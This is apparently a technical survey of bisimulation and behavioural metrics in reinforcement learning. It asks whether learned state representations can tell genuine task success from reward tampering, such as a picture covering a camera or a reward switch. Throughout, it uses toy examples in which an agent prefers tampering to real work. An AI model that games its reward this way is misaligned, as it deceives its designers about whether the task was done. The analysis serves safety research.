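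Coarser abstractions have weaker guarantees, and all of the guarantees concern only observed reward. Planning in the compressed process produces a policy that is optimal in the original process, except with the coarsest abstraction, which preserves only a best action. Q-learning, a method that estimates action values by trial and error, converges to an optimal policy with any of the three finest abstractions. With the abstraction that preserves a best action and its value, the estimates may never settle if the agent's behavior keeps changing, but the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. With the coarsest abstraction, Q-learning can settle on a suboptimal policy.

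A goal that scores whole histories of latent states cannot distinguish bisimilar states, but it can sometimes distinguish states that only a coarser representation merges. For example, Loose and Success may share a latent state, but "wait" leads from Loose to Start and from Success back to Success. Such a goal could use this difference, provided the agent sometimes waits.

### Value equivalence and MuZero

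Values are a common training target in deep reinforcement learning. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) suggests viewing a neural network's latent features as a state abstraction and its remaining layers as a value function defined on that abstraction. If values are the only target, the features need to preserve only what those values depend on.

Such representations often keep the values of only one policy, which can be a poor basis for deciding which states to merge. Lehnert and Littman construct two states whose actions have equal values under a random policy, although the best action differs between the states. An agent limited to a representation that merges them cannot find the best policy.

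A method can also compare the full distribution of returns instead of the average. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) merges state-action pairs whose returns have the same distribution under a fixed policy. The paper proves that the resulting abstraction is never finer than bisimulation if the policy acts the same way in bisimilar states, and predicts that it will be far coarser in practice. Such a method would separate Flickering from Success, since only the returns from Flickering vary. Under a policy that never waits, it would still merge working in Loose with working in Success.

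In 2020, Grimm and colleagues applied a related idea to learned models of the environment in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their definition starts from a set of policies Π and a set V of functions that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment if, for every policy in Π, every function v in V and every starting state, the two agree on

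E[r + γv(s′)],

the expected immediate reward plus the discounted score of the next state. Larger sets leave fewer acceptable models. If Π and V contain everything, the model must have the correct expected rewards and transition probabilities.

The place of value equivalence on the ladder therefore depends on which policies and functions are chosen. For a model that runs on latent states, requiring equivalence for all policies and all functions of the latent state gives the conditions of bisimulation, with expected rewards in place of exact ones. Smaller sets allow coarser models. If V contains only value functions for observed reward, a model may treat Flickering as Success, because the two possible next states in Flickering are worth 11 and 9, which average to 10.

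Adding a function to V can also prevent a merger. Suppose V includes the function that gives each state's value under the intended reward, which is 10 for Success and 0 for Tampered. The expression above then equals 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 from Success and 1 from Tampered, so no value-equivalent model can merge the two states. But the designer would have to learn those intended values from something other than the observed reward.

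Grimm and colleagues count MuZero among the successes of this principle. MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without a model of their rules. One network encodes the board or screen as a latent state, and another computes the next latent state for a chosen action. From each latent state, MuZero predicts the reward, the value and the move its search would favor. Training compares these predictions with recorded play a few steps ahead and does not require the latent state to reproduce the board or screen.

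The value and move predictions put MuZero near the abstraction that preserves a best action and its value, but the reward predictions can force it to keep more distinctions between states. If its recorded games include waiting in Loose, the model has to predict the drop in reward that follows, so it needs a different latent state for Loose than for Success. If the agent never waits in Loose, the training data do not contain this difference. But the training does not penalize a network for keeping Success and Tampered separate.

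## Bisimulation metrics: tampering that can be discovered

In the three-state example, nobody ever takes the picture off the camera. In a real house somebody probably would, and exact bisimulation would then separate Success from Tampered. But it would also separate nearly all other states, because engineers estimate transition probabilities from data and two estimates almost never agree exactly. In work that dates from 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance (*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, 2012). The distance is zero if two states are bisimilar and small if they nearly are.

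### How the metric works

With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the distance between states s and t satisfies

d(s, t) = maxₐ [(1 − c) × |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c × W(P(s, a), P(t, a))].

The first term compares the immediate rewards of action a, and the second compares the states that a leads to. The maximum picks the action for which the two states differ most. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, as the discount γ does. Both are 0.9 in what follows.

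W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, by the same three authors, explains it with a pile of sand and a hole of equal volume. One distribution describes the pile and the other the hole. The work of moving sand is the amount moved times the distance it travels, and W is the least work needed to fill the hole. Here the sand is probability, and the distance it travels from one state to another is d.

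The formula therefore defines d in terms of itself. To solve it, we set every distance to zero and apply the formula repeatedly. The first round measures differences in immediate reward, and each later round accounts for rewards one step further ahead. After n rounds the error is at most cⁿ, so 44 rounds bring it below 0.01 when c is 0.9.

Start and Success are as far apart as two states can be. An agent that waits in either state stays there, and the observed rewards in the two states differ by 1 at every step. The distance d therefore satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 1.

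### A chance of discovery

Suppose that at each step in Tampered, someone discovers the picture with probability p and takes it down, which returns the agent to Start. Success is still permanent. One step after Success, all the probability is in Success. One step after Tampered, a share 1 − p is in Tampered and a share p is in Start. Moving all of it to Success costs (1 − p) × d + p × 1, where d is the distance from Success to Tampered. Both states bring reward 1, so only this future term counts:

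d = 0.9 × [(1 − p)d + p], or d = 0.9p / (1 − 0.9(1 − p)).

The distance is about 0.009 if the chance of discovery per step is one in a thousand, 0.083 if it is one in a hundred, and 0.47 if it is one in ten.

Ferns and colleagues prove that a small distance implies similar values. If V* is the value under the best policy and γ is no greater than c, then

(1 − c) × |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

With c = 0.9, the values of two states can differ by at most ten times the distance between them. For p = 0.01, this allows a gap of 0.83 between Success and Tampered, but their values are 10 and 9.90, a gap of about 0.10. The bound is loose because the metric is based on the worst action after a discovery, which is to wait in Start forever, whereas the best policy tampers again and is usually back in Tampered after one attempt.

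Tampering from Start is still worth about 8.81, against 8.18 for working. Working becomes the better choice only when the chance of discovery reaches about 9% per step, and at that point the distance is 0.44. So in this example, any tampered state the agent would choose to enter is less than half as far from Success as Start is.

The bound applies only to observed reward. If the agent tampers again after each discovery, Tampered has an intended value of 0 and Success has an intended value of 10. Yet at p = 0.01, the distance between the two states under the metric is still 0.083.

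The distance between the tampered and genuine states depends on p and on c, which sets how much later rewards count. With c = 0.9, rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly count, while a discovery with p = 0.01 takes 100 steps on average. Raising c to 0.99 increases the distance from 0.083 to 0.50, and raising it to 0.999 gives 0.91. A designer could use a large c to keep rarely discovered tampering separate from genuine states, but for the same guaranteed accuracy the calculation needs about 4,600 rounds at c = 0.999, compared with 44 at c = 0.9.

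Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, remove the discount and add up reward differences without the factor 1 − c. The distance from Success to Tampered then becomes infinite for any p above zero, because an agent that waits in Start after a discovery loses 1 at every later step. With p = 0 the distance remains zero, so removing the discount does not help with tampering that can never be discovered.

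Ferns and colleagues also built a version of the metric that compares probabilities using total variation, which measures how much two distributions differ in the probability they give each bisimulation class and ignores how similar the classes are. With this version, Success and Tampered are 0.9 apart for every p above zero. It was also 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute in their tests. But it is almost as brittle as exact bisimulation. On a 5 by 5 grid with a high discount factor, it jumped from merging nothing to merging every state as they loosened the criterion. The Wasserstein version compresses more gradually because it gives little weight to small differences in probability, such as a small chance of discovery.

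### Fragile success

Genuine success may also be less stable than tampering, since a clean room needs upkeep but a well-glued picture can stay up indefinitely. Suppose "wait" returns the agent from Success to Start, the other actions keep it in Success, and the agent never leaves Tampered.

Success and Tampered both have an optimal value of 10, since the agent can collect reward 1 forever from either. The metric still puts them far apart. If the agent waits, Success leads to Start and Tampered leads back to itself. Start and Tampered are 1 apart, so the distance between Success and Tampered is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

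Zurek and colleagues describe such metrics as a game. A challenger chooses an action that should expose a difference in reward, and a matcher pairs up the possible next states to keep the difference small. The challenger wins here by choosing "wait". Each state has only one possible successor, so the matcher has no alternative pairing that would make the difference smaller.

A variant called the lax bisimulation metric also lets the matcher answer with a different action. This helps when the same behavior has different names in different states, such as turning left in one room and right in its mirror image. In the fragile-success example the distance is still 0.9, since no action leads out of Tampered. But suppose "work" knocks the picture off the camera, so that Success and Tampered each have exactly one action that leads to Start. The ordinary metric still gives 0.9 because the actions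 differ, but the lax metric gives 0 because the matcher can answer "wait" in Success with "work" in Tampered. Ignoring the names of actions can therefore merge a genuine state with a tampered one if the agent can lose its observed reward equally easily in both.

### The on-policy metric

Waiting in Success determines the distance, even though a competent agent would never do it. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls this the metric's "pessimism". In his example, action a gives a reward of K at every step from one state, and action b gives a reward of K at every step from the other. The best policy gets the same return from both states, but the distance between them grows without limit as K increases.

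His alternative is the on-policy bisimulation metric, which compares only what happens under the current policy π. On the scale used here, it is

d_π(s, t) = (1 − c) × |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + c × W(P_π(s), P_π(t)),

where R_π(s) is the average reward of the actions that π takes in s and P_π(s) is the resulting distribution over next states. Castro leaves out the factor 1 − c, which makes his distances ten times larger when c is 0.9. The maximum over actions is gone, and in the language of the game, the challenger no longer has a choice.

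If the policy always works in Success, the agent stays there and collects 1 at every step, as it does in Tampered. The on-policy distance between the two states is therefore 0, compared with 0.9 for the metric over all actions.

The on-policy distance depends on how much the agent has learned. Under a policy that picks all three actions at random, Success, which is fragile, and its permanent counterpart, Tampered, are 0.18 apart. If the agent always works, except that it waits in Success one time in a hundred, the distance is 0.016, and when it stops waiting there the distance is 0. Waiting in Success lowers observed reward, so ordinary training discourages the only action that distinguishes the two states. An encoder that follows the on-policy metric would separate them early in training and merge them later.

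The on-policy metric also reduces the effect of rare discovery. In the earlier example with p = 0.01, Success and Tampered are within 0.0098 of each other under a policy that tampers whenever it is in Start, compared with 0.083 over all actions. An agent following this policy loses very little reward when the tampering is discovered, because it soon puts the picture back over the camera.

*Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the metric in a way that explains both results. A fixed policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain. We can run two copies of this chain side by side, one from each of the two states being compared, and add up the absolute differences between their rewards at each step, discounting later ones. The metric is the smallest expected total over all ways of linking the two copies' chance events, provided neither copy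 depends on the other's future. Because the total depends only on rewards, the picture over the camera matters only if it changes the observed reward somewhere along the path that the policy takes.

The on-policy metric has a narrower guarantee. Castro proves that it bounds differences in the value of following π, but this bound does not cover actions that π avoids. Le Lan and colleagues state a similar bound for the value of each action under π, but fragile success is a counterexample. If π always chooses to work, the on-policy distance between Success and Tampered is 0, yet waiting once and then resuming work is worth 8.36 from Success and 10 from Tampered.

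### Why practical methods are on-policy

Engineers have good reasons to prefer the on-policy metric. An agent's recorded experience contains one action and one result for each visit to a state. Comparing two states over all actions requires records of every action, including bad ones, in both states. The on-policy metric can be estimated from only the actions the agent took. It also avoids taking a maximum over actions, which causes problems when training neural networks. When Castro trained a network to approximate the all-actions metric on a 31-state grid, he had to guard against overestimating the distances.

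He therefore learned only the on-policy version for Atari games. He took agents trained to play Space Invaders, Pong and Asterix, recorded their play and fitted a second network to the distances. In Space Invaders, the learned distance from the opening frame stayed low at the start of new games and levels and peaked when the agent destroyed an alien. The frames farthest from the opening were typically ones where the agent was about to die. These distances captured more than pixel differences, but they were learned entirely from trained agents' play. As with MuZero's recorded games, they could not reflect actions the agents never took.

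Compression is another reason. Le Lan and colleagues tested several metrics on 100 randomly generated decision processes with 200 states each. They estimated the best value of each unseen state from its nearest known neighbor. The all-actions metric gave worse estimates than the lax metric because it separated states too readily.

In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace several deep learning methods, including deep bisimulation for control, MICo and SimSR, to the on-policy metric. MICo reduces the computation by drawing the two next states independently instead of finding the matching that minimizes the expected distance between them. This doesn't affect fragile success, because the next states are certain when the policy always works.

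The same paper criticizes the on-policy metric for merging too many states. In its toy example, a policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of two states, but through different actions. The average rewards match, so the distance is 0. The revised metric separates these states by comparing individual rewards instead of averages. It would not separate Success from Tampered under a policy that always works, because every reward is 1 in both.

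### Merging within a tolerance

Using a metric to group states requires deciding which distances are small enough to ignore. Ferns and colleagues choose a tolerance ε and a few seed states, then group each seed with the states within ε of it. The table gives the distance from Success to Tampered in each case so far. The on-policy column assumes an agent that tampers in Start and works everywhere else.

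| Case | All actions | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both permanent | 0 | 0 |
| Discovery chance 0.001 per step | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Discovery chance 0.01 per step | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| Discovery chance 0.1 per step | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Tampering permanent, "wait" undoes success | 0.9 | 0 |

With Success as a seed and a tolerance of 0.1, the all-actions metric separates Tampered from Success only if tampering is discovered often or an available action undoes one state but not the other. The on-policy metric merges the two states in all five cases.

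These mergers are reasonable when judged by observed reward. At p = 0.01, the merged state has a value of 9.95, within 0.05 of both original values. The general error bounds are much looser. The simplest, 2ε / ((1 − c)(1 − γ)), is 20 for this tolerance, although no value in the example exceeds 10. A sharper bound that uses the average distance within each group is 4.1.

An encoder could place nearby states a small distance apart instead of merging them. A goal that gives Success 1 and Tampered 0 must then change very steeply between them. At p = 0.01 it has to fall by 1 over a distance of 0.083, about twelve times as steeply as a goal that separates Success from Start. At p = 0.001 the factor is about 112, and a small error in the encoder could erase the gap between the two states.

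Merging within a tolerance leaves one remedy that exact bisimulation rules out, which is a goal that scores sequences of latent states. High is again the latent state that contains Success and Tampered, and Low is the one that contains Start. In the discovery example, the agent sometimes falls from High to Low after tampering but never after real success, so the goal can penalize each fall. At p = 0.01, a penalty of 8 is just enough to make working the better choice, and at p = 0.001 the penalty must be about 89.

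The agent has to learn this from complete runs in the real environment. If it plans with the merged process instead, High has a single average rate of falling, however the agent got there, and tampering still looks better. Real success also has to last for the penalty to favor honest work. If the room gets dirty again on its own as often as someone discovers the picture, honest work incurs the same penalty.

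## Deep bisimulation for control

Castro learned distances from agents that were already trained. Zhang and colleagues, who wanted a driving agent to ignore clouds, made the on-policy metric part of training. In their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), the agent learns to act from latent states while the encoder learns to make the distances between those states match the metric. Few encoders come closer to the one in premise 1 of the merging argument.

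### The training loop

DBC trains three components. The encoder turns a stack of camera frames into a latent state z, a list of 50 numbers. A latent dynamics model takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution. The policy chooses actions from z and learns through soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also estimates the value of each action. At every time step the program does the following:

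1. It encodes the current frames, and the policy picks an action.
2. It stores the frames, the action, the reward and the next frames in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million steps.
3. It draws 128 stored steps at random and shuffles a copy of them, so that each step has a partner.
4. It updates the policy and the value estimates.
5. It updates the encoder on the pairs.
6. It updates the dynamics model to predict the latent state that actually came next.

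For a pair of steps i and j, the encoder's loss is

J = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂(zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(zⱼ, aⱼ)) )².

The first term is the distance between the two latent states, summed over the 50 numbers. The other two terms form its target, which is the gap between the rewards plus the discounted distance between the predicted next states. W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance. For Gaussians with means μ and covariances Σ it has a simple formula,

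W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖²,

so the program does not have to search for the cheapest way to move the sand. It also holds the target fixed during each update, so that the latent states move toward the target and not the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues alternate between the three updates because a single combined loss was less stable. Gradients from the value estimates and the dynamics model also update the encoder, but no part of the training requires it to reproduce an image.

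In the three-state example, suppose the latent states for Success and Tampered are a distance D apart. Both states bring reward 1, and each leads only to itself, so an accurate dynamics model predicts that the next latent states will also be D apart. The experiments used a discount of 0.99, so the loss's target for the distance is at most 0.99D. If each round of training reaches its target, the distance falls below 1% of its starting value after about 460 rounds and keeps shrinking toward zero. DBC's loss therefore penalizes a network for keeping the two states apart, which MuZero's training allows.

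The replay buffer complicates this when real success is fragile. The loss uses the actions the agent actually took, including early ones it would no longer take. If the agent sometimes waited in Success early in training and lost its reward, those steps still push Success and Tampered apart, though newer steps gradually outnumber them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, assuming the policy keeps improving, the metric has a fixed point, which is the on-policy metric of the policy with the highest observed reward. That policy never waits in Success when success is fragile.

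### Experiments with distracting backgrounds

The first experiments used nine tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which an agent learns to move a simulated body. The tasks include spinning an object with a finger, running as a cheetah and walking on two legs. The agent saw only images, and Zhang and colleagues varied the background.

SLAC, which learns its latent states by reconstructing the images, generally performed best with a plain background. When the background had colored circles that drifted about without colliding, DBC performed about as well as before, while the other methods began to decline. When natural videos played behind the body, DBC did substantially better than its competitors. These included DeepMDP, which trains latent states to predict rewards and later latent states, and two copies of DBC's architecture trained with different losses, one for reconstructing images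 and the other for matching each moment with its true future.

To see what information the encoder had kept, they took ten neighboring latent states and averaged the images that produced them. The body was sharp and the background was blurred, so the encoder had placed images of the same pose close together even when the scenery differed. An encoder trained with the drifting circles also worked with natural video, without further training.

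The driving experiment used CARLA, a simulator with realistic images. A car with five roof cameras had 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each to drive as far as it could along a highway with 20 other vehicles. Its reward was the distance gained along the road, minus penalties for collisions and steering. The comparison included soft actor-critic (SAC) working directly from the images.

| Measure | DBC | DeepMDP | SAC |
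|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached 100 m | 24% | 17% | 12% |
| Mean distance | 179 m | 107 m | 123 m |
| Crash intensity | 2,673 | 1,958 | 4,604 |
| Average steering | 7.3% | 10.4% | 16.6% |

The figures are averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps, and the learning curves come from three training runs per method. DBC drove farthest, although DeepMDP's crashes were less severe. DBC's distances varied widely. If only 24% of episodes passed 100 m, those episodes must have averaged more than 400 m to bring the overall mean to 179 m. These results date from 2020, and other researchers have since re-evaluated the method.

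The agent could not tamper with its reward in any of these experiments. The circles, videos and clouds affected neither the observed reward nor the task, so discarding them was right by both standards. The experiments included no detail that mattered to the task but not to the observed reward.

### Clouds and switches

Zhang and colleagues say DBC is robust because the metric "has no direct dependence on the state space". In the driving experiment, the encoder gave similar representations to views with an obstacle on the right, whether it was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck.

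Ignoring differences that do not affect reward is useful as long as the reward reflects everything the designer cares about. But the bisimulation distance between two views of a clean house under different skies is zero, and so is the distance between a clean house and a dirty one whose reward sensor is permanently short-circuited, because neither difference affects the observed reward.

### The causal-ancestor theorems

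The same paper contains material for a strong reply, although it does not discuss tampering. The reply uses a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A variable is a causal ancestor of reward if a path of arrows leads from it to reward. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. The velocities of the cart and pole are also ancestors, because they determine the next position and angle.

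Theorem 3 of the DBC paper links the groups that the bisimulation metric produces to the reward's causal ancestors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the resulting features consist only of those ancestors. By Theorem 4, the latent state "encodes information about all the causal ancestors of the reward". They infer that an encoder trained on one reward will also work for any other reward whose causal ancestors are a subset of the first reward's. As evidence, they froze an encoder trained on walking and used it successfully to learn standing and running.

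Suppose a switch lets the agent set its own reward. The switch is then an ancestor of observed reward, and so is the task state if real success also earns reward. Intended reward depends only on the task state, so all its ancestors are also ancestors of observed reward. If this reading of Theorem 4 is right, an encoder trained on the corrupted signal still keeps everything the designer needs, and a goal defined on the latent state can rank real success above tampering.

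Theorem 3 relies on a result from the block MDP paper, in which Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that an abstraction is a bisimulation if it keeps all ancestors of reward and drops every other variable. States with the same ancestor values have equal rewards, because reward depends on nothing else. They also have equal chances of reaching each combination of ancestor values, because everything that affects an ancestor is itself an ancestor. This proof is correct, but it shows only that keeping the ancestors is enough to get a bisimulation. The reply depends on the converse, that a bisimulation which compresses as far as possible still keeps them all.

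### The OR example

The converse fails in a small example. One variable records whether the task is done, and another records whether the switch is on. Observed reward is 1 if the task is done, the switch is on, or both, and 0 otherwise. "Work" completes the task with probability 0.5, "tamper" turns on the switch with probability 0.9, and "wait" changes nothing. Both changes are permanent.

| Task done | Switch on | Observed reward | Intended reward | Latent state |
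|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 | High |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 | High |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | High |

Both variables directly affect reward, so both are ancestors, and an abstraction that keeps them has four latent states. The largest bisimulation has two. It merges the states in the last three rows because they all give reward 1 and no action leads from any of them back to the state in the first row. The result is the two-state process from the three-state example. Its latent state records whether at least one of the two variables is true, but not which one. Intended reward is 1 in two of the merged states and 0 in the third, so no function of the latent state can equal it.

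In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues prove Theorem 4 by first showing that changing a variable that is not an ancestor leaves the bisimulation distance at zero. They then argue that changing an ancestor can change present or future reward, and that the distance is positive when it does. This second part is weak because changing an ancestor does not always change reward. Turning on the switch raises the reward from 0 to 1 if the task is not done, so those two states are a positive distance apart. But if the task is already done, turning on the switch does not affect present or future reward, and the distance is zero. Likewise, completing the task does not change the observed reward once the switch is on.

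The proof therefore establishes only that each ancestor matters in some states. Recovering an ancestor's value from the latent state requires that the ancestor matter in every state. The example breaks this unstated assumption but satisfies the ones the paper states, since its state consists of separate variables and a causal graph describes how each one changes from one step to the next.

The theorem still holds if read literally, because the latent state carries some information about the task. Low implies that the task is not done. If all four states are equally likely, the latent state supplies 0.31 of the 1 bit needed to know whether the task is done. But the inference to new rewards fails, because the intended reward's only ancestor is on the list and the encoder still cannot support that reward. The walking experiment avoided this problem, presumably because a fallen body soon stops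 earning reward for walking, so the walking reward itself separates standing from lying down.

Dean and Givan had published a similar case in 1997. Their example has three true-or-false variables, A, B and C, and the reward is 1 when A is true. B affects the chance that A will be true at the next step, but only if A is currently false. B is therefore an ancestor of reward, yet the coarsest partition separates states by B only when A is false. Its three groups are "A", "not A, with B" and "not A, without B". They also remark that keeping some variables whole and dropping others "cannot express most partitions".

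This pattern is called context-specific independence, which means that one variable stops affecting another once a third takes certain values. Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020) use it in *CAMPs* to reduce the computation needed for planning. Their planner restricts the agent's behavior so that parts of the problem become irrelevant. For example, a robot that stays out of certain rooms can ignore the obstacles in them, and one that stays indoors can ignore the weather. Turning on a tampering switch similarly makes the task irrelevant to observed reward.

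### When the theorem does protect the distinction

The OR example relies on two features, and changing either can restore the distinction between tampered and genuine states. The first is a ceiling on the reward. If the rewards from the task and the switch were added together, a finished task with the switch on would bring a reward of 2. Tampering would then raise the reward after real success but not after earlier tampering, so bisimulation would keep all four states apart. However, a ceiling is a natural assumption. The shower robot's short circuit already gives it the maximum reward, so a clean house can't increase it.

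The second feature is permanence. Suppose a "reset" action turns the switch off. A robot that has only tampered then falls back to reward 0 when it resets, while a robot that has done the task keeps its reward. The largest bisimulation now has three groups, one containing both states in which the task is done and two containing a single state each. A state's group then determines its intended reward exactly, so the reply succeeds.

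It succeeds for the metric that compares all actions, but DBC learns a different metric. Zhang and colleagues define the distance with a maximum over actions in the proof of Theorem 4, while the encoder's loss uses the actions in the replay buffer. As with fragile success, the on-policy distance between tampered and real success is zero once the agent stops resetting the switch, and only old exploratory resets in the buffer would keep the two separate.

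### Keeping whole variables

Some later work assumes the stronger reading of the theorem. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, cite the block MDP paper as proof that the ancestors of reward correspond to the coarsest bisimulation partition. They adapt DBC's loss to train robot arms in simulations with randomly colored tables and backgrounds, so that the policy transfers to a real arm. The misreading is harmless there because table color is not an ancestor of reward. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) still defines its causal states through bisimulation.

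The misreading helps in one method, from *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The method first learns which variables affect reward and which affect one another. Its abstraction then keeps the full value of every variable that affects reward, directly or indirectly. The paper describes this abstraction as minimal and equivalent to bisimulation, but in the OR example it has four latent states when two would be enough. A designer wants the extra states because they let a goal refer to the task variable directly.

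However, the method has to find the ancestors from data. It predicts reward with and without each variable, and keeps the variable if including it improves the prediction on average by more than a set threshold. Knowing whether the task is done improves the prediction only while the switch is off. If the switch is off in 1% of the recorded steps and the task is done in half of those, the average improvement is 0.01 bits, compared with 0.5 bits if the switch is off half the time. An agent that has learned to tamper mostly records steps with the switch on. As the share of these steps grows, the average improvement falls below any fixed threshold and the abstraction drops the task variable.

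Keeping the switch off throughout training avoids that problem. Observed reward then equals intended reward, and an encoder that tracks only the task would give a later tampered state the same latent state as Start. A goal defined on the encoder's latent states would favor real success. But Zhang, Lyle and colleagues show that if a variable never changes in training, an abstraction that includes it fits the training environments just as well as one that leaves it out. Training with the switch off therefore does not determine how the encoder will respond when somebody turns it on.

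Another option is to group states by the reasons for an outcome. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) define a cause as a minimal set of variable values that guarantees a chosen effect, and group states that satisfy the same causes. They prove that grouping by relevant variables is never coarser than grouping by causes. How many distinctions the causes preserve depends on the chosen effect, even when the effects are defined only by observed reward. In the OR example, a reward of 1 has two causes, "task done" and "switch on", and grouping by them keeps all four states apart. A reward of 0 has only one cause, "task not done and switch off", and grouping by it gives Low and High again.

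Grouping by causes and keeping whole variables both require a state already divided into meaningful variables. Schmidt and colleagues' method also requires the full model of the process. A robot with a camera starts from pixels, and no single pixel records whether the task is done.

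## What trained encoders keep and discard

Premise 1 of the merging argument is that an encoder merges any two states that never differ in observed reward. Deep bisimulation for control (DBC) trains encoders toward that ideal, but its original experiments mainly measured how well the agent drove or walked. An agent can drive well even if its encoder still records the clouds, so good performance doesn't show how much the encoder discards.

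Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, measured this directly. They compared five methods that train distances between latent states to match the on-policy bisimulation metric or a variation on it:

- DBC itself.
- DBC-normed, which Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong introduced in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021). It limits the length of the latent vectors.
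- MICo, which draws the next states independently.
- SimSR, from Zang, Li and Wang's *SimSR* (2022). It compares latent states by the angle between them.
- RAP, which corrects the estimated reward gap for randomness in the policy's actions.

Two baselines use no such distance. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains its encoder only through the agent's value estimates. DeepMDP adds one loss for predicting the reward and another for predicting the next latent state (self-prediction).

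### The denoising factor

The tests again used the DeepMind Control suite. In 20 tasks the agent received numbers such as joint positions, and in 14 it received images. Luo and colleagues combined these tasks with many kinds and amounts of distraction, for 370 configurations in all. They appended random numbers to the joint positions and replaced the backgrounds of the images with photographs, videos or static. The background made up 92.6% to 99.7% of the pixels, depending on the task.

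Because the experimenters added the noise themselves, they could change it and leave the task state alone. To score an encoder, they took an observation from the agent's experience and produced 16 copies with the same task state and different noise. They also drew 16 unrelated observations from the same experience. If P is the average latent distance to the copies and N the average distance to the unrelated observations, the denoising factor is

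(N − P) / (N + P).

The factor is 1 for an encoder that ignores the noise completely and 0 for one that separates noisy copies as widely as unrelated observations. If unrelated observations are 3 apart on average and noisy copies are 1 apart, the factor is 0.5.

In these experiments a high factor is good because the noise is irrelevant to the task. The same calculation could use a genuine state and a tampered state with equal observed rewards as the two "copies". A factor of 1 would then mean that the encoder had merged them, as premise 1 assumes.

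### Benchmark results

SimSR had the best returns and denoising factors on most tasks with numerical inputs, and RAP had the best returns on most image tasks. DBC did worst overall, but not on every task. On a version of the cart-and-pole task with rare rewards and strong noise, it averaged 527 out of 1,000, while SAC scored 0.

The table gives average scores, also out of 1,000, for two tasks with 32 strong noise inputs. The "normalized" columns give scores with layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in each latent state to a common average and spread.

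| Method | Walker run | Walker run, normalized | Finger turn hard | Finger turn hard, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 635 | 535 | 178 | 496 |
| DeepMDP | 348 | 776 | 168 | 926 |
| DBC | 24 | 343 | 98 | 96 |
| DBC-normed | 629 | 760 | 415 | 473 |
| MICo | 456 | 611 | 207 | 335 |
| RAP | 649 | 662 | 111 | 201 |
| SimSR | 761 | 762 | 885 | 917 |

DeepMDP, which has no metric loss, roughly matches SimSR once it has layer normalization. SimSR itself depends heavily on its self-prediction loss, and its returns fell when Luo and colleagues removed it. RAP's success on images is not much evidence for metrics either. Its published settings give the angle between latent states a weight of one millionth, which Luo and colleagues say almost disables metric learning.

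Returns and denoising factors also depend on which states an agent visits, so using them to compare methods is not quite fair. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second encoder with the metric loss alone, on experience collected by a SAC agent. This encoder removed some noise, but less than one trained by self-prediction alone. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement.

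This weakens premise 1 as a description of working systems. In training, only the metric loss penalizes an encoder for keeping Success and Tampered apart. Reward prediction and self-prediction only require the latent state to retain enough information, so an encoder that separates the two states can satisfy both perfectly. Most of the measured denoising therefore comes from a loss that allows the encoder to merge the two states but doesn't require it.

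### Persistent differences under each loss

Luo and colleagues also document that the published DBC code departs from the formula in the DBC paper in a way that matters for tampering. To compare two latent states, the code converts the gap x in each of the 50 numbers to x²/2 if x is below 1 and to x − ½ otherwise, then averages the results. To compare the predicted next states, it averages the gaps without converting them.

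Suppose the latent states for Success and Tampered differ by 0.1 in a single number, and the dynamics model correctly predicts that this difference will last. Their current distance is 0.1² / 2 / 50 = 0.0001. The rewards are equal, so the target is 0.99 × 0.1 / 50, or about 0.002. This is about twenty times the current distance, so the loss pushes the two states apart. The distance equals the target only when the gap is zero or 50. Layer normalization in the image encoder would normally prevent the gap from reaching 50.

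DBC as programmed can therefore violate premise 1, but only by accident. It would exaggerate a permanent difference in the wallpaper just as readily, which may be one reason it filters noise badly. DBC-normed applies the same conversion to the current and predicted gaps, a correction that makes it more faithful to bisimulation. Its target for the distance between Success and Tampered is 0.99 times their current distance, so the distance shrinks toward zero and the two states merge again, as they do under the formula in the DBC paper.

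MICo can assign a positive distance to two bisimilar states, and even to a state and itself, but an exact fit still gives bisimilar states the same latent vector. Its network computes the distance between two latent vectors as the average of their squared lengths plus a multiple of the angle between them. If two states have the same rewards and matching transitions under the policy, the target for the pair equals the target for each state paired with itself. Fitting these targets exactly requires the two vectors to have equal lengths and an angle of zero between them.

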